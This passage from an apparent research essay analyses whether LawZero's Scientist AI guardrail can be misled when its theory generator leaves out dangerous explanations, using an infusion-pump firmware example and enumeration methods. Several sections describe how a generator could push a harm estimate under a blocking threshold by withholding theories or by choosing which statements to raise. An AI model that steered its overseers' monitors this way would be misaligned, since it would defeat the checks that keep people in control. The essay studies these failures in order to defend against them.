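There is a similar result in medicine, where AI systems draft notes from recordings of consultations and a second model checks each note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of notes that differed in a single fact and tested eight checker designs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the sound one when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

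Rewording the instructions or taking votes did not produce usable detection. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6%. These methods also need a transcript that contains the missing facts. A reader can compare a list of theories with the data, but the data do not contain the missing theories.

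The reviewers in all these experiments were models, so the error rates may not carry over to people. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors. The two-worlds proof, however, applies to any reviewer.

### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have argued about this problem for decades. Inference to the best explanation is the practice of believing whichever available theory explains the evidence best. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that people can compare only the theories they have thought of, and all of these may be poor, which would make the winner merely "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the best of these theories is probably true, a person must already believe that the true theory is more likely than not to be among them, and comparing the theories gives no reason to believe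 that.

Van Fraassen rejected two possible answers. The first is that people have a natural talent for hitting on the right theories. He replied that evolution selects for what has worked in the past, which doesn't guarantee that new theories will succeed. The second is that scientists have to choose from the theories they have. He replied that being forced to act on an option is no reason to think it a good one. A stranded walker may jump a crevasse because a night in the open means almost certain death, without believing that the jump will probably succeed. A guardrail is in the same position whenever it has to permit or block an action. It must use the estimate it has, but that doesn't make the list of theories any better.

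A more promising answer is to replace all-or-nothing belief with probabilities based on explanatory merit, and Scientist AI does something like this. But averaging over a short list of theories relies on a stronger assumption than the one van Fraassen attacked, because dividing the posteriors by their sum treats the truth as certain to be on the list.

Van Fraassen's condition is also too weak for a guardrail. In the firmware case, the two listed theories had a combined posterior of 0.8 in the full calculation, so the truth was probably on the list. By his standard this was not a bad lot, but omitting the third theory still changed the guardrail's decision.

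Van Fraassen also argued that the best available theory is probably false. On his argument, there must be many theories that nobody has formulated and that fit the evidence equally well. These theories contradict one another, so most are false, and there is no reason to think the known one is an exception. He said he thought this argument was flawed, but held that believers in inference to the best explanation could not say why. Taken at face value, the argument would count against every theory anyone has proposed. The history of science gives more specific evidence that scientists overlook serious rivals.

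### Darwin's missing rival

John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that besides the two hypotheses people may be arguing about, there are "probably a thousand more which are equally possible" but which nobody is equipped to conceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets his remark beside a historical argument from the philosopher Kyle Stanford's 2006 book, *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Stanford argued that in field after field, scientists could think of only one or a few theories that the evidence supported well, and later scientists then found radically different theories that the same evidence would have supported equally well. This happened several times in mechanics on the way from Aristotle to Descartes, Newton and the present. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably missing serious theories too.

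He worked through one example in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006). In 1868, Charles Darwin proposed a theory called pangenesis, in which every cell of the body sheds tiny particles he called gemmules. The gemmules circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive cells, which pass them on to the offspring. There they direct growth or lie dormant for generations. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, why an animal can regrow a lost limb, why ancestral traits reappear, and how offspring could inherit characteristics a parent had acquired during its life, as Darwin believed they did.

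In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, the parent's body causes the features of the child's body. Darwin did not consider that both might be effects of a common cause, the hereditary material that parent and child share, as they are in modern genetics. According to Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not*, he failed to see that a common-cause theory could explain as much as his own, even after his cousin Francis Galton presented one. Darwin wrote to a friend that if pangenesis was stillborn, he felt sure it would some day reappear.

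A causal diagram of Darwin's theory would have shown arrows from the parent's body to the gemmules and from the gemmules to the child's body. A reader could have checked every pair of variables for a missing arrow without finding the rival theory, because the shared material was not one of the variables.

Novick and Scholl draw a more hopeful lesson from the same episode. Darwin's critics did not accept pangenesis, even though they had no better theory. George Henry Lewes, an English writer on science, granted that pangenesis brought together more facts than any earlier attempt, but objected that all its elements were inferences. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns, from the existence of gemmules to their supposed ability to multiply. Both wanted evidence, separate from the theory's explanatory success, that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin claimed. Novick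 and Scholl argue that biologists have long held theories to this standard, and that it protects them from believing a theory merely because they can't think of a rival.

So readers can withhold belief from a theory without naming its replacement. That helps against a generator that proposes exotic causes, but offers little protection in the firmware case. The two listed theories rely on things an engineer can confirm, such as the documentation and how pumps sometimes restart after an update. Both would pass Delpino's test. Biologists could also leave the question of heredity open for decades, but a guardrail has to decide before the other AI acts.

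### A generator that knows more than its reader

Philosophers who reject van Fraassen's bad lot objection usually have human scientists in mind. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén distinguishes replies that revise inference to the best explanation from replies that call the objection fallacious, incoherent or misguided. Both kinds of reply have a different force when the list of theories comes from a generator that knows more than the person reading it.

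Peter Lipton and Stathis Psillos each argued that scientists need largely true background knowledge to rank theories reliably, and that this knowledge also helps them come up with the right theories to compare. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen, reply to Psillos in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that a premise is still missing. Even if the best of all explanations were generally true, people choose only from the ones they have come up with. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, also finds Lipton's and Psillos's arguments unconvincing, but denies that believing an explanation can be justified only by comparing it with rivals.

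The appeal to background knowledge is plausible for experts who write their own lists. An engineer with twenty years' experience of infusion pumps has good reason to think their list of likely faults contains the real one. But when a generator writes the list, the generator may have most of the relevant knowledge. It could use that knowledge to include the best theories or to identify the one worth leaving out, and the reader would need comparable knowledge to tell which it had done. Iranzo's alternative doesn't help, because the guardrail's answer depends on each theory's probability relative to the others, however well justified each one is alone.

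Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, revises the rule instead. Before inferring that the best explanation is true, a person must have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which normally happens only late in an inquiry. This is sensible advice, but "easily available" is ambiguous when someone uses a theory generator. If it means available to the user, the alarm theory may not count, and the user can meet the condition without seeing that theory. If it means available to the generator, the user can't meet the condition without trusting the generator.

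Other critics of Stanford reply that modern science searches more widely than Darwin could. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber point out that a community can find theories that none of its members would find alone, and that scientific communities are now much larger and better connected. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) discusses the same objection, that the failures of individual scientists do not entail a failure of science as a whole.

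Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, answered that the biggest changes in science have made it more conservative. Nineteenth-century gentlemen could pursue odd ideas at their own expense, but professionals need their colleagues' approval to get posts and grants. He cited an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above invented studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. The experiment shows that reviewers are biased against unorthodox work, but it is less clear that this bias outweighs the vast growth in the number of people looking for alternatives.

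A wide search protects the reader only if someone other than the list's author carries it out. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of a missed rival depends on how the scientific community is organized and how long a theory has been around. By both measures, a rival is less likely to have been missed when thousands of ambitious people have tried for a century to replace a theory than when a generator has just written a list for one user, however widely the generator searched.

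Dellsén's point is about probability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a list omits a serious theory, looks for one and finds nothing. If the reader would find an omitted theory 90% of the time, the chance drops to about 4%. If the reader would find it only 20% of the time, the chance drops only to about 26%, so the search provides little evidence that nothing serious is missing.

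A last group of critics doubts that past oversights are good evidence about the present. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* denies that history gives evidence of missed theories in particular fields, though it accepts that defenders of current theories must give reasons to think that no serious rivals remain. Philip Kitcher, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put the burden on the doubters: "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". This is a reasonable demand among scientists, since nature does not choose which theories they overlook, and anyone who finds a rival has good reason to publish it. But the reader of a generated list may be unable to name the rival that Kitcher asks for.

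Stanford's historical induction applies more strongly to the human readers who have to notice an omission than to the AI generator that made it. Stanford based the induction on the limits of theorists, not on the faults of their theories, because today's theories may be far better than Darwin's while today's scientists are probably no more imaginative than their predecessors. A capable generator is a new kind of theorist, so the record of human failures is weak evidence about how much it will overlook.

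## The case that a neutral estimator makes the generator's omissions harmless

LawZero's main defence against a biased generator relies on the estimator rather than on human readers. In their March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because no proposal from the generator takes effect unless the estimator approves it. On this view, an engineer reading a theory about pump firmware can ignore who wrote it and ask only whether the estimator scored it fairly.

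Fornasiere and colleagues call an estimator neutral if its answers would be the same whatever anyone wanted to happen. They hope to achieve this through training. The estimator starts as a random network, which is very unlikely to have a coherent goal, and training moves it toward the probabilities that an idealized scientist who only wants to understand the world would assign. No training signal may carry information about the effects of the estimator's answers. For example, if it puts the risk of an update at 1%, it never learns whether a hospital then installed the update. They call this property consequence invariance, and it rules out standard reinforcement learning.

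If the training works, a neutral estimator should give a false theory a low probability, but that leaves open what happens when the estimator never receives a true theory.

### Provers and verifiers

Fornasiere and colleagues appeal to a tradition in theoretical computer science that pairs a powerful but untrusted prover with a limited but trustworthy verifier. Suppose the verifier wants to know whether 8,051 is prime. If the prover answers "83 × 97", the verifier can multiply them and see that 8,051 is not prime, without trusting the prover. If the prover sends the wrong factors, the verifier rejects them.

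But a prover can also send nothing. If a verifier assumes a number is prime whenever it receives no factors, a prover can make it misclassify 8,051 by withholding them. Untrusted advice is therefore safe only if the verifier's default without advice is safe. A guardrail that blocked every action until the generator proved it harmless would meet this condition, since an omission could at worst block a harmless action. Scientist AI's guardrail instead permits actions by default, so a generator can help a dangerous action get through by leaving out the danger. Debate between models, which Fornasiere and colleagues cite as a related idea, adds an opposing model that might supply the missing argument.

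Research on computer security shows that a trustworthy filter can guard against an untrusted generator's bad proposals but not against its omissions. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation, Not Selection*, tried to recover a company's access rules from a log of requests that it had permitted or denied. A generator proposes rules, a filter removes any rule that would permit a request logged as denied, and a selector picks a small set of the remaining rules that covers the permitted requests. Even if the generator is unreliable or hostile, the final rules never permit a request logged as denied. But the selector is guaranteed to find a nearly minimal set only if the generator has proposed every rule in the best set.

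Kumar and colleagues tested several generators with the same filter and selector on two invented companies, each with nine true rules. For the first company, a conventional pattern-finding generator proposed close matches for 80% of the true rules, and the selected sets permitted 4.8% of the new requests that they should have denied. Adding proposals from the language model Claude Opus 5 raised the first figure to 96% and lowered the second to 1.3%. Five runs on each of two invented companies are limited evidence, but the reason for the difference is general. A selector that never receives the right rule has to cover the same requests with other rules, which can fit the log perfectly but permit too much on other requests.

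### The Explainer and the Predictor

LawZero's mid-2026 design, described by Bengio and colleagues, makes omissions less damaging by giving the generator a smaller role. The generator, called the Explainer, receives a question, such as whether installing the update would harm a patient. It proposes a small set of relevant statements but doesn't decide whether they are true. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system uses those probabilities to randomly draw truth values. The Predictor then estimates the chance of harm given those values. The system can repeat this with other sets of statements and average the results. The Predictor can also answer the question directly, which is faster but less reliable.

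In the 2025 design, leaving out a theory shifts its probability to the others, which is how the firmware estimate fell from 13.1% to 1.4%. In the mid-2026 design, leaving out a statement doesn't treat it as false, so whatever probability the Predictor gives to an alarm failure can still influence its answer.

The law of total probability shows how much protection this gives. For any statement S,

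P(harm) = P(S) × P(harm | S) + P(not S) × P(harm | not S)

If S is "the update silences the alarm when the battery is low", the numbers from the firmware example give an answer of 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.01375 = 0.131. If S is instead "the update restarts each pump once", the answer is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.179, which is also 0.131 because the cases without a restart include the alarm failure. An unrelated statement, such as one about the weather, would give 0.131 too.

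A Predictor is coherent if its probabilities fit together according to the rules of probability. The Explainer cannot shift a coherent Predictor's answer by choosing which statements to raise, so its omissions do no harm. The only complication is sampling noise, which the system can avoid by adding up both cases, as in the formula.

This is an advantage over the 2025 design, and it doesn't require an honest generator. But a fully coherent Predictor would give the same answer without an Explainer. Bengio and colleagues include one because a neural network's quick answers can be incoherent, especially on unfamiliar questions, and because nobody can compute the average over every relevant statement. The argument that omissions are harmless therefore fails where the Explainer is most useful.

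### When the Predictor is incoherent

Suppose a Predictor judges the alarm failure correctly when a statement mentions it, but otherwise overlooks it. The table compares its answers with those of a coherent Predictor.

| Statement the Explainer raises | Coherent Predictor | Predictor that overlooks the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 0.014 |
| The update restarts each pump once | 0.131 | 0.014 |
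| The update silences the alarm on a low battery | 0.131 | 0.131 |

The Explainer's choice of statements determines which of the Predictor's errors get corrected. Raising the alarm statement corrects this error. If the Explainer never raises it, the answer is only as good as the Predictor's unaided guess. If the Explainer raises the restart statement instead, the error remains, and a reader may find 1.4% more convincing because it comes with a relevant statement that has a believable probability.

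A neutral Predictor's errors may favour no outcome overall, but a generator can still choose among them by choosing which statements to raise. Suppose the correct estimate is 7%, the guardrail's threshold is 5%, and each statement the Explainer could raise produces an answer with an independent random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A statement chosen at random takes the answer below the threshold about 16% of the time. A generator with ten statements to choose from has at least one that does so about 82% of the time. Averaging over many sets of statements reduces random errors, but not errors that the generator has selected for their direction. To exploit this, the generator would have to anticipate the Predictor's responses, which is plausible if the two train together.

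The Predictor also depends on the Explainer during training, when it learns about unobserved causes by assigning probabilities to statements the Explainer proposes. LawZero wants this process to remove inconsistencies. But training can reveal a conflict between the Predictor's quick estimate of harm and its beliefs about the alarm only if some question or statement mentions the alarm. If the Explainer consistently avoids the subject, the Predictor's unaided guesses are likely to be worst on that subject. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to the kinds of harm question that the guardrail asks. This should help, although a question about harm in general need not mention alarms.

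Bengio and colleagues' main safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add more than an acceptable amount of risk even behind the guardrail. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar training error. The second is the most that training could multiply that share. They expect the share to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated underestimates. In their example, a chatbot guardrail has to misjudge 10,000 messages. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

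They don't assume that errors are independent in reality, and omissions are one way errors can be linked. An Explainer that never mentions alarms, paired with a Predictor that fails to account for them, would underestimate the risk of every update that disables an alarm. The theorem also defines the Predictor's answer to include any averaging over the Explainer's statements. The theorem therefore appears to require an Explainer whose training is also free of signals about consequences, which is more than the March overview requires of a generator. The mid-2026 paper does not specify how to train the Explainer.

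### Claims that the Explainer must consider

Bengio and colleagues forbid one kind of omission. Under their Requirement 4.6, if a question involves a report that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include a statement about whether that claim is true. They record most training text as "this source said X", which leaves open whether X is true.

Suppose the pump's manufacturer has published a bulletin saying that the update does not affect the alarm, and the question given to the system includes that claim. The Explainer must then raise the statement "the update does not affect the alarm". If the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.8, the system must also account for the 0.2 probability that the update does affect the alarm, even though the bulletin denies this, and the answer is 0.8 × 0.01375 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.131. A program could check whether the Explainer has raised the required statements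 by comparing them with the claims in the question.

The requirement's main purpose is to stop the Predictor from merely imitating what people say. Bengio explained in a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that verified facts make up only a small part of the training data. Having to judge whether each reported claim is true gives the system much more practice at separating truth from assertion.

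The requirement guards against the omission of a claim only if somebody has made that claim in material that the question includes. If nobody has mentioned the alarm, the Explainer can leave it out. If the bulletin says only that the update "improves reliability", the Explainer has to consider that claim but nothing more specific. It can still leave out other explanations of the bulletin, such as that the manufacturer never tested the alarm on a low battery.

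### Training a generator to find every good theory

The 2025 design is also meant to make the generator itself omit fewer theories. Its designers propose training the generator as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a neural network that learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score. A theory's score is its prior multiplied by its likelihood. Training that only maximizes the score can lead a generator to produce a single theory, whereas a perfectly trained GFlowNet would produce the three firmware theories 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Training a GFlowNet requires a way to score the theories it encounters, but not a collection of good theories to copy or the total score of all possible theories.

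Training can correct the generator's frequencies only for theories that come up during training. Suppose only the documented theory and the restart theory come up, and their scores are in the ratio five to three. A generator that produces them 62.5% and 37.5% of the time matches those scores exactly, so it shows no training error even though it never produces the alarm theory. A generator can miss a whole region of good theories in this way, and that region corresponds to the undiscovered mountain in the designers' altimeter comparison.

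The designers distinguish this from a milder failure, in which the generator finds the right region but gets some details wrong. Developers can estimate such errors and set the guardrail's threshold more cautiously. Estimating the error is much harder for a region that training has never reached, because the training results don't show how large it is. In a space small enough to enumerate, developers can compare the generator's output with the exact posterior. When the designers published the proposal, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains.

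The designers' remedy of supplying all existing human theories suits this kind of training, because a GFlowNet can learn from a theory that it didn't produce. If somebody adds the alarm theory, its score is two-fifths of the leading theory's, but the network almost never produces it. Training can then correct the mismatch, and the network may learn to propose related theories, such as an alarm that fails during a restart. Requirement 4.6 of the mid-2026 design has a similar effect, because published theories enter the data as claims that somebody made. But a library of scientific theories is unlikely to include anything about one pump's firmware, so developers would have to add material such as fault reports and recall notices.

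### The harm bound

In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tried to bound the true probability of harm without knowing which theory is true. Their first result covers a rule that picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. The result assumes independent observations from a fixed source and a list of distinct theories that includes the true one. With enough data, the true theory then has a higher posterior than any other. If the rule picks a different theory, that theory's product must be at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior is smaller, its harm probability must be at least as high. The rule may therefore overestimate the danger but won't underestimate it. The theorem includes no bound on how much data this takes.

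A second result does not require independent observations. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their posteriors. It retains each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own, and returns the highest harm probability among them. In the firmware example, the posteriors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 100%, 37.5% and 20% of their running totals. With α = 0.1, the guardrail retains all three and returns 0.60.

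If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the probability that the guardrail never underestimates the harm, however long it runs, is guaranteed to be at least 1 − δ. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05, so α must be below 0.01 if the true theory's prior is 0.2, and below 0.00005 if it is 0.001. If the true theory is missing, its prior is zero and no positive α is small enough. Without the alarm theory, the guardrail still returns 0.02, as it did under the first rule, and nothing indicates that the guarantee no longer applies.

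More data won't necessarily fix this. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories that best match the distribution of the observations. But a theory can match the observations well and still be badly wrong about harm. For example, thousands of logs from pumps running on mains power could make the documented theory look nearly certain even if the alarm fails when the battery is low.

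The bound can also fail in practice even when the true theory has a positive prior. For each proposed action, the guardrail has to find the most alarming theory that is still plausible, and Bengio and colleagues list doing this efficiently as an open problem. If the search misses that theory, the guardrail's maximum is too low. Their experiment did not test this, because the guardrail could consider all 1,024 possible settings of the simulated game it used, including the true one. In the game, an agent chose among ten actions, and the game exploded if the reward was too high. Even with the true setting included, a small α blocked almost every action, while an α close to 1 led to frequent explosions.

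The mid-2026 design replaces this explicit list with a prior that is positive for every causal model its language can express. But the design's safety theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior's probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the available data would make even that posterior assign a high probability to a given hazard.

### Withheld knowledge

In his 2025 talk, Bengio described a predictor that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He accepted that, in the worst case, there are "things it knows that can be deduced, but it doesn't tell us". He argued that with enough data and computation, people could still trust its confident answers, and that this would be enough for safety if they refused to act whenever it was unsure.

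Harm is usually a matter of probability, so he proposed asking whether the ideal posterior probability that the update harms someone is below 5%. That question has a definite yes-or-no answer. A guardrail that permits an action only after a confident "yes" has the safe default that a verifier needs, because it blocks the update if the predictor has relevant information but answers "unknown".

This works only if the predictor detects its own uncertainty. In the firmware case, the Predictor that overlooks the alarm answers 1.4%, not "unknown". By the mid-2026 paper's standards, this is a failure of epistemic caution, which means not being confident when the ideal posterior isn't. With the tolerance set at 0.1, an answer fails if it is below 0.05 when the ideal posterior is above 0.10. Here the answer is 0.014 and the ideal posterior is 0.131.

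Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the ideal posterior on nearly all the questions it will face, which may not hold if the Explainer steers training away from a subject. They also accept that the Predictor may remain overconfident on rare questions, and their guarantees don't cover adversarial questions. This is a serious gap for a guardrail, because the AI agent it guards chooses which actions to propose, and therefore which questions the Predictor has to answer.

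## The case for enumerating every theory a grammar allows

An estimator can score only the theories it receives, and human readers can prove that a theory is missing only if they think of it themselves. If the required format has a grammar, a computer program can avoid both limits by using the grammar's rules to write out every theory up to some length, scoring each one, and comparing the results with the generator's list. The program is ordinary code that people can inspect, so nobody has to trust the generator.

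The two-worlds proof doesn't rule this out, because a machine working through a small grammar has time to name every candidate.

### Checking the firmware theories

Suppose each theory about the infusion pumps is that the alarm never fails, that it fails under one condition, or that it fails under two conditions joined by "and". There are six possible conditions: the pump has the new firmware, its battery is low, it is restarting, and the opposites of these three.

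The program first writes out all 43 theories: one with no condition, six with one and 36 with two. It then merges theories that mean the same thing, which leaves 19. For example, "new firmware and low battery" is the same as "low battery and new firmware". "Low battery and not low battery" never happens, so it is the same as "the alarm never fails".

Next, the program scores each theory on the data. Suppose that in the logs, the alarm always worked on the old firmware, whatever the battery level and whether or not the pump was restarting. It also worked on the new firmware with a charged battery and no restart. These results rule out 16 of the 19 theories. The remaining theories are that the alarm never fails, that it fails when a pump with the new firmware restarts, and that it fails when a pump with the new firmware has a low battery. If the generator listed only the first two, the program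 reports the third as a witness.

The simplest general rule is to report any missing theory that scores at least as well as the worst theory on the generator's list. Here the low-battery theory is as long as the restart theory and fits the logs equally well, so the two tie and the program reports the omission. But in the original example, the restart theory had a posterior of 0.3 and the alarm theory 0.2, so the alarm theory falls below the worst listed theory and the program would accept the shortened list. A generator could exploit this rule by listing only its highest-scoring theories.

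A safer rule sets the reporting cutoff independently of the generator's list. For example, the program could report every missing theory with at least a tenth of the best theory's posterior. The alarm theory has two-fifths of the best theory's posterior, so it would be reported. Scoring every theory is better still, because the program can then add up the scores to get the correct denominator for Bayes' rule. Here, the total would show that the two listed theories hold only 80% of the posterior. If the missing 20% all predicted certain harm, the risk would be 21%, so the guardrail has good reason to block the update. Because the listed theories predict an average risk of 1.375%, a missing share below about 3.7% could not push the estimate past the 5% threshold, whatever the missing theories predicted.

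Such a result is a conditional coverage certificate. It shows that the list includes every theory that the grammar can express within the size limit and that scores above the threshold on these data under the chosen scoring rule. A theory that needs three conditions exceeds the size limit in the example, and a different scoring rule could change which theories score above the threshold. Raising the size limit would not add a theory that the grammar has no terms for.

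### How fast the lists grow

The main difficulty is the number of theories. Consider formulas built from a variable x, a constant c, addition and multiplication. A formula with n operations has n + 1 places for x or c. The number of ways to bracket it is the nth Catalan number, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. The total is therefore

Catalan(n) × 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹

| Operations | Formulas | Time to score them at one millisecond each |
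|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.002 seconds |
| 1 | 8 | 0.008 seconds |
| 2 | 64 | 0.06 seconds |
| 3 | 640 | 0.6 seconds |
| 4 | 7,168 | 7 seconds |
| 10 | about 35 billion | 1.1 years |

An eleventh operation would multiply the total by 14. Merging reduces the numbers but doesn't stop the growth. If the program can adjust each constant separately, the eight formulas with one operation contain only three new functions: x + c, c × x and x × x. The others repeat these, reduce to a constant, or, like x + x, are special cases of c × x.

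The number of possible causal diagrams grows even faster. Three labelled variables form three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction. That gives 27 diagrams, two of which are loops, leaving 25. Five variables allow 29,281 loop-free diagrams, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. A computer checking a billion diagrams a second would need about 130 years to check all the ten-variable diagrams. Even if someone fixed the order of 20 variables, so that each could affect only later ones, 2¹⁹⁰ (about 10⁵⁷) diagrams would remain.

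Requiring that people can read the theories helps here, because readable theories are short. Scientist AI's prior also favors short theories, but this helps less than it seems to. Each extra operation multiplies the number of formulas by up to 16, but it also adds about four bits to each formula's code, which divides that formula's prior probability by about 16. These effects roughly cancel, so the formulas just beyond a size limit may together have nearly as much prior probability as those just inside it. We need the data to tell whether the longer formulas matter.

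### Every formula for the expansion of the universe

Astrophysicists have used enumeration on real data in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a dataset. Most symbolic regression programs try formulas partly at random, keep the best ones and vary them, so they may never try the right one. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) replaced this partly random search with a complete list of formulas.

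Each formula could use up to ten symbols, drawn from a variable, adjustable constants, reciprocals, powers and the four operations of arithmetic. The program first found which arrangements of symbols could form a formula, then filled in each arrangement in every possible way. This produced 5.2 million valid formulas, which merging reduced to 134,234. Of these, 119,861 had constants to fit. For formulas with ten symbols, generation and merging took 46 minutes on 196 processor cores.

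The program then scored each formula by the amount of information needed to state the formula and its constants and to correct its errors on the data. Scientist AI would use a similar score. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, explains that, under a suitable prior, ranking formulas by this score is effectively the same as ranking them by posterior probability.

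Bartlett and colleagues applied the method to the universe's expansion rate, using 32 measurements based on the ages of stars in galaxies and, separately, 1,590 exploding stars. The standard formula, the Friedmann equation from general relativity, scored worse than 38 other formulas on the galaxy data and 36 on the exploding stars. The best formula for the galaxy data was simpler than the Friedmann equation and, by this score, about 1,240 times more probable.

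This result is compatible with standard cosmology, because a simple formula can beat the true one when there are so few data. When Bartlett and colleagues simulated galaxy data from the standard formula, they found that it would need about a thousand measurements of current precision to rank first. But the result shows how enumeration exposes omissions. A list containing only the Friedmann equation would look complete to most readers, but the program would immediately produce 38 witnesses. Nearly all of the best 150 formulas agree where most of the data lie, but they diverge rapidly for more distant parts of the universe. A prediction about those parts therefore depends heavily on which formulas are listed, just as a prediction about a low battery depends on which firmware theories are listed.

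Bartlett and colleagues also tested whether ordinary search programs miss simple formulas. They used 100,000 error-free data points from an undisclosed formula, which turned out to be the bell curve of the normal distribution. Enumeration found it with seven symbols. Four leading search programs missed it, although two of them ran for ten hours on 24 processor cores. A fifth program, which Desmond's review includes, found a version with 11 symbols. This is only one benchmark, but it shows that a generator can miss a short, exact answer by accident.

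In another of Desmond's examples, the ranking depended heavily on the scoring rule. Cosmologists think that a burst of expansion called inflation happened just after the Big Bang. They have many theories about the energy field that drove it, but effectively only three measurements to test them with. With a prior based only on length and the number of different symbols, the top formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of the field. Desmond thinks it unlikely that a sensible physical theory would produce this formula. Starobinsky's model, a standard one in the literature, ranked 1,272nd. When he instead used a prior learned from published theories of inflation, different formulas came first. Whether a list of theories passes can therefore depend on the prior. Enumeration makes this easier to check, because a program that has already fitted every formula can rank them again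 under a new prior without another search.

The method can handle only short formulas. Desmond estimates that a typical run with up to ten symbols takes about 200 processor-hours. Because the running time grows exponentially, much more computing power would add only about one symbol. He expected a planned rewrite to raise the limit to about 13. Researchers have since applied the method to the distribution of dark matter, in *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing* (2026), and to dark energy, in *Is Dark Energy Dynamical?* (2026). In both papers, the guarantee covers only formulas that use the chosen building blocks and fit the size limit.

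Long formulas are hard for other methods too. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that discover equations, reports that every known kind of symbolic regression recovers a smaller share of formulas as the formulas get longer. A search program might still find a long formula that enumeration can't reach, but its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

For real data, the size limit may not matter much. In both expansion datasets, the best-scoring formula had five symbols, and scores got worse as formulas grew longer. Bartlett and colleagues argue that once scores start to worsen with length, a longer formula is unlikely to beat the best one already found. This is good evidence about which single formula is best, but weaker evidence about the combined posterior probability of the many longer formulas.

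### Ruling out theories in bulk

A program can rule out a family of theories without scoring each one if it can prove that they all score too badly to matter. In this technique, called branch and bound, the program builds theories piece by piece and works out the best score any completion of each unfinished theory could achieve. If even that score is too poor, the program discards every completion at once.

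Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, used this technique to find every good decision tree for a dataset. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions whose endpoints, called leaves, each give a prediction. A tree's score is the share of records it gets wrong plus a penalty for each leaf, so lower is better. A Rashomon set contains every model that scores nearly as well as the best one. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

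Suppose the best tree scores 0.10, the program must find every tree that scores up to 0.11, and each leaf adds 0.01 to a tree's score. A half-built tree has four leaves so far, and the finished ones get 8% of the records wrong. Its score can't be lower than 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12, even if the unfinished parts make no mistakes, so the program can discard every tree that begins this way. The program can often raise this minimum. If two records have identical features but different outcomes, for example, any tree must get at least one of them wrong.

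On Monk2, a small standard dataset, Xin and colleagues found about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a program that samples trees according to their posterior found 488 distinct trees. Other common methods found about 20,000, most of which weren't near-optimal. This suggests that drawing many samples is a poor way to check a list for gaps.

No one can read 100 million trees, but a program can compute what they imply. Xin and colleagues calculated each feature's smallest and largest importance across all the near-optimal trees. A guardrail could similarly calculate the highest probability of harm that any well-supported theory gives. That probability wouldn't depend on which theories a generator showed.

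Later programs are faster or cover more cases:

- Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, list trees from best to worst, up to a hundred times faster than Xin and colleagues' program. If the program stops after 10,000 trees, no tree it hasn't reached can score better than the last one it produced, so even an interrupted run gives a certificate for the best theories.
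- Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, save time by estimating how well a half-built tree could turn out, instead of proving a limit. On a dataset called Churn, their program took 35 seconds where Arslan and colleagues' took about 34 hours. Where an exact list was available for comparison, it found more than 98% of the trees on average.
- Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, handle measurements such as battery level directly. Earlier programs needed someone to turn them into yes-or-no questions first. If the only question were whether the battery was below 20%, a theory that the alarm fails below 7% could not appear. Heile and colleagues found that using only a few cut-off points can miss many good trees and some important features.

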